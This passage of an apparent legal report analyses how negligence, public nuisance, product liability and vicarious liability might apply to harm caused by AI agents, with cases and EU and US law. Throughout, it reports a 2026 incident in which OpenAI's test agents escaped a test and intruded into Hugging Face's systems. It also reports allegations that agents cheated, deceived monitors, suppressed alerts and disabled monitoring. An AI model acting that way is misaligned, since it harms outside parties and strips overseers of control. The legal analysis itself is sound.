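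Neither comparison guarantees success, since judges decide case by case how much leniency to allow. It may also be hard to prove which model was involved. A developer that provides its model through its own servers can log what users do with it. If it publishes the weights instead, the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan notes that this gives developers a reason to publish the weights, which is the riskier form of release.

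OpenAI has admitted that its agents were responsible for the July intrusion, so the dispute would be about its precautions. An earlier alarm would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and staff had let a test run continue after the June alert. OpenAI could in theory argue that another alert would have made no difference, but it probably would not want to tell a jury that.

### Losses that are only financial

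A claimant who proves duty, breach and causation can still lose under the economic-loss rule, which usually bars recovery in negligence for a purely financial loss. A person who is injured or whose property is damaged can usually recover for that harm and for the financial losses that follow from it, such as lost wages. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock negligently damaged a steamship's propeller, and the company that had hired the ship lost the use of it during the repairs. The company did not own the propeller, and the US Supreme Court refused it compensation.

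The rule exists because financial losses spread widely. When a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes for months, local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that the businesses could not recover those losses from the gas company. Otherwise their suppliers, and their suppliers' suppliers, could have recovered too, and it would have been hard to say where to stop. There are exceptions for people in a special relationship, such as a contractor and the shopkeeper whose premises he is renovating, but OpenAI was not running its tests for Hugging Face's benefit.

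Ramakrishnan describes a hypothetical case much like the July intrusion. In it, an agent repeatedly gets into someone's online database. It destroys nothing, but the owner spends a great deal to understand and defend against the threat. He concludes that tort law currently gives the owner no remedy. He cites *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), in which Intel sued a former employee who had sent critical emails to thousands of its staff. California's Supreme Court ruled against Intel because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor made them work less well.

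Hugging Face has a better claim than the owner of that database because it had to rebuild machines after the attack. A court might accept this as property damage, though OpenAI could reply that the hardware was unharmed and that reinstalling software is just another expense. Section 502, the state hacking law LASST relies on, expressly lets owners recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, but only from someone who acted knowingly. A negligence claim doesn't require proof that the defendant acted knowingly, but it may not cover these losses.

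### Ramakrishnan's two reforms

Ramakrishnan proposes that courts close this gap by widening the developer's duty of care. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents whose actions, such as fraud, would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. A victim could then recover a purely financial loss, but would still have to prove that the developer had been careless.

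He ties the duty to crimes and intentional torts because a broader duty would cover too much. If everyone had to avoid causing financial loss, the economic-loss rule would disappear. A duty not to help others commit fraud would expose a programming teacher to lawsuits over what her pupils did later. An AI developer is different, he argues, because it created both the agent and the agent's tendency to misbehave. Developers have also promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour. He cites a partial precedent from 2023, *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners*, in which New York's highest court let a claim proceed against an investment bank for carelessly supervising an employee who had defrauded an outsider, although the loss was purely financial.

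The proposal would help a company like Hugging Face if "release" includes losing control of an agent. Ramakrishnan appears to intend this, since he mentions developers who lose control of a model and discusses harm from models used only inside a company.

One objection is that limiting the kinds of wrongdoing does not limit the number of victims. If agents shut down a large hosting service, thousands of its customers might lose business, and the concern behind the gas-leak decision would apply again. A court could allow claims only from the owner of the system that the agents entered, but then the customers would get nothing. Another objection is that judges should leave such a change to legislatures. Ramakrishnan considers his proposals modest enough for courts but acknowledges that borrowing from federal hacking law would create a "novel" duty.

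Intent is still a problem here, though a smaller one. Many acts are crimes only because of what the person intended, so a court would have to decide what the agent was trying to do. Ramakrishnan thinks an agent that can pursue goals can have intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. This is easier to accept here than in a criminal case, because the agent's supposed intention would only help to define the harm, and the developer would be liable for its own carelessness.

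His second reform would make breach easier to prove. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say what had gone wrong inside, but the court let him recover damages because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. Lawyers call this principle *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". Ramakrishnan would apply it to AI models that plainly malfunction, either by doing something that would be seriously unlawful for a human or by violating a clear expectation of safety. Proof of the malfunction alone would allow a jury to find the developer negligent. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

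This would spare claimants some of the work that the Hand formula requires and help those who cannot find an expert to testify. Most people who understand frontier models work or used to work for the companies that build them, or depend on those companies for access. METR, for example, employs several people who came from leading laboratories.

Ramakrishnan addresses the objection that claimants would stop looking for evidence of a company's internal failures. Negligence suits have often exposed such failures because claimants had to prove them. He replies that it is unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation that benefits everyone else, and that claimants would still have a reason to investigate because evidence of serious misconduct can lead to punitive damages. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after allegedly receiving encouragement from ChatGPT, has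 accused OpenAI of rushing the model to market over its own safety researchers' objections.

A more serious difficulty is that AI agents may not be enough like barrels. Herbosch emphasises that every AI system makes mistakes, however well its developer has built it, so a mistake alone is weak evidence of carelessness. The reform therefore works best for extreme behaviour that good safeguards would almost always prevent, such as breaking into another company from a supposedly sealed test, rather than for errors like booking the wrong hotel.

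Making it easier to sue could also make developers less willing to look for problems or report them. Much of what a claimant would use against OpenAI comes from reports the company itself published. Ramakrishnan concedes that any form of liability has this effect. He suggests that legislatures could add extra damages when a developer has failed to investigate or disclose the harm it caused, but doubts that this would be enough without regulation.

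### Herbosch's case for small changes

Herbosch, who teaches law at KU Leuven in Belgium, thinks many scholars exaggerate how much AI disrupts the law. They point out that AI is complex, opaque and unpredictable, and that many of its benefits go to people who don't pay for it. He replies that medicines and other familiar products share these features, and that courts have managed them for decades. He concludes that tort law needs "targeted refinements" rather than a new system.

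Under his approach, a developer's two main duties are to build a reliable agent and to tell deployers what it can and cannot safely do. The more a deployer knows about the agent, the more care it must take. A hospital that knows its diagnostic tool often misses small tumours should have a doctor check the scans. If the developer hid the weakness, the developer bears more of the blame. This gives developers a reason to explain their agents well, because a deployer that understands an agent is less likely to cause harm with it.

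Herbosch also explains why a court should not demand perfection. A tool that looks for tumours can raise a false alarm or miss a tumour, and reducing misses usually means accepting more false alarms. A missed tumour is generally worse, so under the Hand formula developers should put more effort into preventing it. But at some point further training costs more than it is worth. A developer is not automatically negligent when a rival's tool or a human does better.

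This works well for tools that do one task. Herbosch limits his argument to existing and foreseeable systems, which he says can perform specific tasks but lack general intelligence. That description no longer fits the leading agents, which can both write software and negotiate contracts. How accurately an agent performs a task is also a poor guide to how it might harm outsiders. A high score on ExploitGym shows that an agent is good at hacking, but not whether it will attack the wrong target.

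Financial losses expose a larger weakness. Herbosch mentions that negligence law sometimes limits recovery for them, but says little more because, as he correctly notes, AI does not change which kinds of harm the law recognises. However, AI agents act mainly through computers and will often cause financial losses without damaging anything. The law of fraud or hacking usually provides a remedy when a human causes such losses on purpose, but there may be none when an agent causes them and no human intended it. Ramakrishnan's wider duty addresses this problem and could count as one of the targeted refinements that Herbosch recommends.

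English lawyers have also mostly favoured adapting existing law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026. In its January consultation draft, the taskforce took the view that AI has no legal personality, so responsibility must fall on people or companies, and that courts can apply ordinary negligence principles to them. Such statements do not bind courts, though judges have relied on the taskforce's earlier work on cryptocurrency. A court in Hangzhou, China, has likewise applied ordinary fault principles to a chatbot's error.

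Official guidance can help courts decide what reasonable care requires. In January 2026, Singapore's government published a voluntary framework for AI agents that advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access and to make particular people accountable for it. A claimant could use the framework to show that these precautions were well known, although a company that ignored them would not automatically be negligent.

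### Public nuisance and California's suit

California has avoided these difficulties by suing for public nuisance and under the Unfair Competition Law rather than for negligence. It filed its case against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026.

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Blocking a road and polluting a river are traditional examples. A public official can ask a court to stop the nuisance without proving that any particular person lost money, so the economic-loss rule does not bar the suit. The state also does not need Hugging Face to join the case.

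California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers everyone who relies on computers connected to the internet. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the state describes models that cheat, disobey instructions and try to deceive their monitors. The state also cites OpenAI's own report in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

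OpenAI could answer that its agents attacked particular companies, which can bring their own claims, and that a risk of future attacks does not interfere with a public right. American courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends beyond its traditional uses. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, reasoning that nuisance law was not meant for the sale of products. California's courts have been more receptive, and OpenAI's testing is an activity, not a sale. But the paint was a lasting hazard in many homes, while California must show that occasional escapes amount to a continuing danger.

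The claim under the Unfair Competition Law may be easier to prove, because that law also covers deception. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it removed safeguards, missed signs of escape and broke its own internal policies. To show deception, the state would compare what OpenAI said with what it did, and would not need to prove what information the agents had or which precaution would have stopped them. The outcome will depend on how specific OpenAI's promises were.

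California wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also seeks restitution, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalties would come to $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but they could be enormous if the court counted every misleading statement that reached the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Those penalties were calculated mostly by counting individual marketing materials.

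The order could matter more than the money, but it would be hard to write. A judge would have to decide how OpenAI must contain and monitor its experiments, even though OpenAI's own engineers have struggled to contain and monitor them. An order to monitor the agents would not be enough if they can switch off their monitors.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. He said OpenAI would continue to work with the attorney general on safety standards for the whole industry. California disputes that OpenAI has been transparent, saying the company answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

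Other states have brought similar claims over different harms. At least eight were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Florida's suit, filed on 1 June, six weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, accuses the company of endangering children and others. It combines several theories that lawyers might use in a case about an AI agent. The Florida Attorney General asks the court to end a "dangerous public nuisance" and hold Sam Altman personally liable. The state also pleads negligence and strict liability and seeks damages, as PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports.

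As of early December 2026 no court is reported to have ruled on any part of California's case.

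## Product liability

Unlike a negligence claim, a product liability claim is about what a company sold rather than how it behaved. If a defect in an AI agent injures someone, the agent's maker may have to pay even if the victim cannot show that anyone at the company was careless. This helps victims who cannot find out how the company built the agent. But they must still show that the agent is a product, which software makers have long disputed, and that it caused a kind of harm for which the law compensates.

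### How makers became liable to strangers

In the nineteenth century, someone hurt by a faulty product could usually sue only the business that had sold it to them. Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer, and one of its wooden wheels collapsed and threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from a supplier and could have found the defect by inspecting the wheel. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a carmaker owes a duty of care to the people it can expect to use the car, even if it has no contract with them.

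MacPherson still had to prove carelessness, and mass production made that harder. In 1944 Justice Roger Traynor of California's Supreme Court argued that makers should pay for injuries from defective products even if they had taken reasonable care, a rule called strict liability. He reasoned that outsiders could not see what had gone wrong in a factory, and that a company could spread the cost of injuries through insurance or slightly higher prices. His court adopted the rule in 1963, and most other states followed. Courts later extended it to bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes.

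In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the New York University law professor Catherine Sharkey argues that courts have repeatedly adapted product liability law to technologies that could hurt people on a new scale, and that AI is the next such technology.

### What counts as a defect

A bottle with a hairline crack has a manufacturing defect because it differs from what its maker intended. If the design makes every bottle too thin to hold fizzy drinks safely, the bottles have a design defect. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger that isn't obvious.

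Most claims over AI agents will be about design, because manufacturing defects will probably be rare. Copies of software are normally identical, though a damaged file might qualify as a manufacturing defect. A claimant could also argue that a developer's published rules for its models are the intended design, so any breach of them is a manufacturing defect. Judges would probably resist this argument, because the tendency to break the rules comes from training and is present in every copy.

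American courts use two main tests for whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a safer alternative would have reduced the expected harm by more than it cost, which is much the same comparison as the Hand formula, applied to the product itself. Sharkey accepts that most courts now judge designs by something like a negligence standard. But the claimant can focus on the product without showing what the company's engineers knew or neglected. California goes further by requiring the maker to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury (*Barker v. Lull*, 1978).

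### An agent that does not ask first

Suppose a company sells farmers an AI agent that can send out drones to spray pesticide. The agent misreads a calendar and sprays a field where a neighbour's workers are picking fruit. It has no step requiring the farmer's approval before it sprays.

Suppose 10,000 farms use the agent and each sprays 50 times a year. If approving a spraying takes a minute and a farmer's time is worth $30 an hour, each approval costs 50 cents, or $250,000 a year across all the farms. Suppose also that without approvals there are ten poisonings a year, each doing $200,000 of harm. Some farmers will approve without looking, so requiring approval might prevent only six of the ten poisonings. That would still avoid $1.2 million of harm a year at a cost of $250,000, so the agent would be defective without the approval step.

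An agent that asked permission for every action would be a worse alternative design. If each farm's agent takes 2,000 actions a year, the approvals would cost $10 million, several times the harm they could prevent. Farmers would also get used to clicking "yes" and catch fewer mistakes. The claimant's best alternative design is therefore an agent that asks only before actions that are dangerous or hard to undo.

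The consumer-expectations test is harder to apply because few people have settled expectations about farming agents. Much would depend on the company's advertising. If it promised that the agent could run a farm unattended, a farmer might not expect the agent to ask permission but would expect it to check whether a field was empty. A line in the manual telling farmers to check the calendar would not necessarily protect the company from liability, because the fruit pickers never saw the manual and a warning is a poor substitute for a cheap safety feature.

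If the company built its agent on an AI laboratory's model, Sharkey argues that the laboratory could be liable as the maker of a defective component. She also cites *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held that equipment makers could be liable for failing to warn sailors about asbestos parts that others had added. That was a maritime case, and its rule is narrow because it covers only equipment that requires the dangerous part. A laboratory whose model works well with an approval step could argue that leaving the step out was the company's decision.

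### Service, speech or product

All of this assumes the agent is a product. Courts have traditionally exempted services from strict liability, because doctors and architects exercise judgment in each case and should be liable only if they do so carelessly. Software often looked more like a service than a product, particularly when a programmer wrote it for one customer.

Courts have also been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which ones to eat. The federal appeals court in California held that the physical book was a product but the information in it was not. Earlier cases had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court distinguished those cases because a chart is a technical tool. Sharkey notes that an AI system has since put someone in hospital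 by misidentifying a mushroom, and doubts that liability should depend on whether its answer was more like a book or a chart.

Sharkey would instead have courts consider whether the software is mass-produced and can cause widespread harm. The ordinary version of ChatGPT would be a product, while an agent that a developer had trained on one law firm's files might be a service. This test is more sensible than looking for a physical object, but many agents combine a mass-produced model with instructions and tools for a single customer. A court would then need to find out which part caused the harm. She also suggests the simpler approach of holding liable whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply.

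Agents may be easier to classify as products than chatbots. When a chatbot encourages someone to hurt themselves, it does the damage through words, so its maker can raise a free speech argument. That argument is harder to make for an agent that sprays a field or deletes a file, because it is difficult to describe those actions as expressing an idea.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The leading American ruling on AI as a product involves Character.AI, a chatbot app that lets users talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, became deeply attached to a character based on *Game of Thrones* and killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The company argued that its app was a service and that its characters' words were protected speech.

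In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in Orlando, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She held that the app was a product insofar as the claims arose from its design rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained that the app did not verify users' ages, that its characters imitated human mannerisms, and that users could not screen out indecent content. These claims concerned design, even though the conversations had ultimately harmed Sewell. Conway also said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

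The judge let Garcia pursue a claim against Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had supplied the underlying model and helped build it into the app. If other courts agree, a laboratory could be liable for an agent that another company sells, provided the laboratory took a substantial part in building its model into the agent.

Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and her ruling does not bind other courts. The free-speech group FIRE, on its page about *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, objects that she analyzed the constitutional issues only briefly and superficially. The law professor Eric Goldman warned in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this might give claimants false hope, though he also thought lawsuits might overwhelm the AI industry. The parties agreed to settle in January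 2026, so no appeals court will review the ruling. But other judges can adopt Conway's reasoning, and Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the ruling as part of a wider move by courts to examine how software is designed.

### *Raine v. OpenAI* and Florida's suit

The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died after confiding in ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their claims include strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They point out that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material, and allege that it chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This is a good argument under the risk-utility test because it identifies a safer design that OpenAI already knew how to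 build. OpenAI has replied that Adam misused ChatGPT by getting around its safeguards, but misuse is a weaker defence when the maker could have foreseen it.

The case has moved slowly. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California grouped it with 11 others and paused them all until a judge could take charge (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and Adam's father opposed it. By late July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected the number to reach 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lawyers to lead the claimants' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). As of early December there were no reports that a trial had begun, and the litigation could last for years.

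A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to dismiss the case or to wait for the state proceedings.

Florida's June 2026 suit also treats ChatGPT as a defective product. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* reports that the complaint criticises the lack of real age checks in the free version. This resembles one of the design claims that survived in *Garcia*. The state also alleges that Altman cut short the safety testing of an earlier model, GPT-4o, and that OpenAI spent 1 to 2% of its computing power on safety after promising 20%. These allegations would help the state's negligence claim more than its product liability claim, because the amount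 of testing a product received does not determine whether it is safe.

No decision on Florida's claims has been reported as of early December. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October and that their complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. OpenAI is also asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss a private suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The claimant, whose husband died in the attack, has also had to answer a free-speech defence, so this issue remains open after *Garcia*.

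### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Tesla has already lost a jury trial over Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that acts in the physical world. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

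The claimants said the car should also have had a restriction to keep drivers from using Autopilot on roads like that one, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the harm at $129 million. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), $59 million of that was for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had settled separately. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

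Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court in Atlanta, and no decision has been reported as of early December.

Business groups supporting Tesla argue in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They stress that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed, and that automatic braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for hazards that aren't there. They also say that the other two features, a driver-facing camera and a restriction to mapped highways, were not standard at the time. However, General Motors had been selling a system with both since 2017. An uncommon feature can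 still be a reasonable alternative, so Tesla's better argument is about causation, since McGee had his foot on the accelerator and his eyes on the floor and might have crashed anyway.

The punitive damages are more vulnerable on appeal. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve them. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who is suing OpenAI over an allegedly defective product, has also asked the court to overturn the verdict against Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that if the court won't do that, he wants it to limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. He and his allies also say that excessive awards discourage innovation.

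For AI agents, the division of fault is probably more important than the amount. Many developers tell users to supervise their agents, as Tesla told drivers to watch the road. *Benavides* suggests that a user's inattention reduces the maker's share of fault without removing it, at least when the maker could have foreseen the inattention. The farmer who approves a spraying without reading the message is in McGee's position. Under Florida law each party pays only its own share, so the injured fruit pickers could lose most of their compensation if the farmer had no money or insurance.

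The case also shows how much claimants depend on access to evidence. Bloom penalised Tesla in October 2025 after an independent researcher recovered crash data. Electrek reports that Tesla had told the claimants this data did not exist.

### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) deals with several of these problems. It replaces a 1985 product liability law and applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules.

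The new directive expressly makes software a product. It covers AI systems whether a customer installs them or uses them over the internet, so a developer cannot avoid the directive by calling its agent a service (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). Information, such as the content of an e-book, is still not a product. A claim over an agent's bad advice might therefore face some of the same arguments as in *Winter*, though the agent itself is clearly covered.

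A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release, its effect on other products connected to it, and relevant cybersecurity requirements. Under a recital in the directive's explanatory preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Like California's section 1714.46, this stops a developer from avoiding liability just by blaming the agent.

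#### Who can claim, and for what

Only natural persons, not companies, can claim. They can recover for death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. If an agent tidying a computer's files wipes a family's only copies of their photographs, the family can claim the cost of recovering them. A company cannot claim anything under the directive if the same agent wipes its accounts.

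The directive does not cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy, or discrimination by themselves. If an agent sent someone's savings to a fraudster, published their medical records, or rejected them for a job because of their race, the victim would need to rely on another law. For the losses it covers, the directive is more generous to victims than its predecessor. It removes a €500 threshold for property damage, and states can no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries.

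#### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. But once a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to comply, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If a defect is established and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume causation.

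Another presumption, which could matter more for AI, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after the company has disclosed its evidence. The claimant then need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The court presumes whichever the claimant could not prove, and the company can try to rebut the presumption. Suppose the family whose photographs vanished receives thousands of pages of logs, and experts still cannot explain why the agent chose that folder. The family might well have lost under the old directive, but now it could win by showing that a fault in the agent was the likely explanation.

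The effect of the presumption will depend on how readily judges find that proof is excessively difficult. If they do so in every AI case, developers will in effect have to prove that their agents were safe. If they expect claimants to hire experts first, the presumption will help few people with small losses.

#### Updates and open-source software

Under the 1985 law, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect had probably appeared after it released the product. That defence no longer works if the manufacturer controlled the cause of the defect and that cause was software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer that learns of a way to hijack its agent and does nothing can therefore be liable for attacks on agents it sold earlier. A large enough update can also count as a new product, so developers cannot rely for long on having released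 a model before 9 December.

Manufacturers still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, even with the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, though some states can remove this defence. A developer could not easily use it for an agent that breaks out of a test after July 2026, because the Hugging Face incident made that danger public.

The directive exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a program for free is exempt, but a company that sells an agent containing that program is liable for any defect in the program. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a laboratory that gives away a model's weights while selling related services. The laboratory would probably struggle to show that the free release was separate from its business.

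#### How far states have got

The deadline for EU countries to write the directive into national law is also 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A year before the deadline, most governments were still working on drafts or bills, and Germany's cabinet approved its bill only in December 2025. In countries that miss the deadline, people will not be able to rely on the directive directly against a company. Judges there will have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows, which may be enough to treat software as a product but probably not to create new presumptions.

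### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Claimants who proved that a defendant had broken a duty of care could also have relied on a presumption that the breach had influenced what the AI system did. The presumption would have applied if that influence was reasonably likely and the system had caused the damage.

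The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Critics had argued that the new product liability rules and the EU's AI Act already burdened companies enough.

But the two directives were meant for different cases. Product liability mainly reaches manufacturers, whereas the withdrawn directive would also have applied to a business that carelessly used somebody else's agent. It could have helped both companies and individuals claim for any loss that national law compensates, including a purely financial one. These claims now depend on each country's law. French law can compensate a purely financial loss caused by carelessness, while German law generally does not. The directive would have left that difference in place but made it easier in both countries to connect fault to harm.

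### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about safety, or supplying a system in an unreasonably dangerous condition. A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Developers could not avoid liability through their terms of service, and foreign developers would need a representative in the United States whom claimants could sue. States could keep stronger rules.

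The bill covers more harms than ordinary product liability does, including financial and reputational injury. That would help the person whose savings an agent gave away, who has no claim under the European directive. It would also expose developers to many more claims, and a court might hesitate to apply rules developed for cases like exploding bottles to every bad investment an agent makes.

Congress cannot remove the free-speech defence by statute, because it rests on the Constitution. But the bill would spare claimants the argument over whether AI systems are services or tangible goods, which has taken up much of the early litigation. Congress has not passed the bill, and like the Hawley–Murphy bill, it will lapse when the session ends in January. It will then need a new lead sponsor because Durbin is retiring.

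### Applying product liability to Hugging Face

Hugging Face did not buy the agents that attacked it, but this would not prevent a claim in the United States, where bystanders can sue. Hugging Face could also argue that a safer design was possible, since OpenAI could have run the tests with its monitors switched on.

The claim would probably fail before a court reached these questions. OpenAI had never distributed the research prototype, so product liability would not cover it. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but customers bought a safer version than the one in OpenAI's private experiment. Treating the experiment as a product because of those sales would be a large extension of the law. Hugging Face's losses would also be a problem, because the economic-loss rule restricts product claims as well as negligence claims.

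The EU's new product liability directive covers manufacturers that make products for their own use. It can apply to a product that was never on sale, provided that the product is first used in the EU as part of a commercial activity. A laboratory that tested its agents in Paris could therefore face claims over a model it had never released. But Hugging Face could not bring a claim, because it is a company. Individuals could not claim if the agents had merely copied their private data, since the directive covers data only if it is destroyed or corrupted.

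The result would be different if OpenAI had sold the agent and a customer's copy had broken into a hospital and shut down its equipment. Injured patients could then sue OpenAI over the design in either the United States or Europe. Product liability begins only when a product reaches the market or goes into service, which is a weakness because developers often test their most capable agents, with the fewest restraints, before then.

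## Vicarious and strict liability

A business can be liable for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution and sold nothing defective. Under vicarious liability, it pays for a wrong committed by someone else, usually an employee. Under strict liability for dangerous activities, it pays because it chose to do something unusually risky, such as blasting rock. Either rule would help someone harmed by an AI agent, because neither requires proof that the company itself was careless.

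### An employer's liability

Suppose a bakery's delivery driver looks at his phone and hits a cyclist. The cyclist can sue both the driver and the bakery, even if the bakery trained him well and checked his record. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, "let the master answer". The usual reasons for it are that the bakery profits from the deliveries, decides how its staff make them, and is more likely than the driver to have the money to pay damages.

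The rule covers only what employees do within the scope of their employment. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), an English judge said that a master is not liable when his servant is "on a frolic of his own". A driver who stops for coffee on his round has made a detour and is still at work, but one who takes the van to another city to see a friend is probably on a frolic.

Some courts define the scope of employment more broadly. In *Bushey v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship turned some wheels on the dry dock's wall. Water flooded in, and the ship slid off its blocks and fell against the wall. The sailor was not doing anything for the Coast Guard. Judge Henry Friendly still held the government liable because it could have foreseen that crew members crossing the dock would do some damage, even if nobody could have predicted this particular damage.

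Employers are not normally liable for harm caused by independent contractors. If the bakery hires an electrician who carelessly starts a fire next door, the neighbour must usually sue the electrician, who runs his own business and chooses his own methods. The bakery can still be liable if it was careless in choosing him or if the work was inherently dangerous.

### An employee that cannot commit a wrong

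If the law treated an AI agent like an employee, a company could not defend itself by showing that it had supervised the agent carefully. The agent's knowledge could also count as the company's, as a human employee's often does. Both changes would help LASST in its suit over the Hugging Face intrusion, where the main difficulty is proving that OpenAI acted knowingly. An agent's written remark that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" would be evidence against the company. OpenAI could hardly argue that the hacking was outside the scope of the agents' work, since it had set them hacking tasks.

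But an employer is liable only for a wrong that its employee committed. If the bakery's driver hits the cyclist because he has a heart attack that nobody could have foreseen, he was not careless, and neither he nor the bakery owes her anything. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* identifies this as an obstacle to applying the doctrine to AI. Software that owes no legal duties cannot breach one, so the company has no wrong to answer for.

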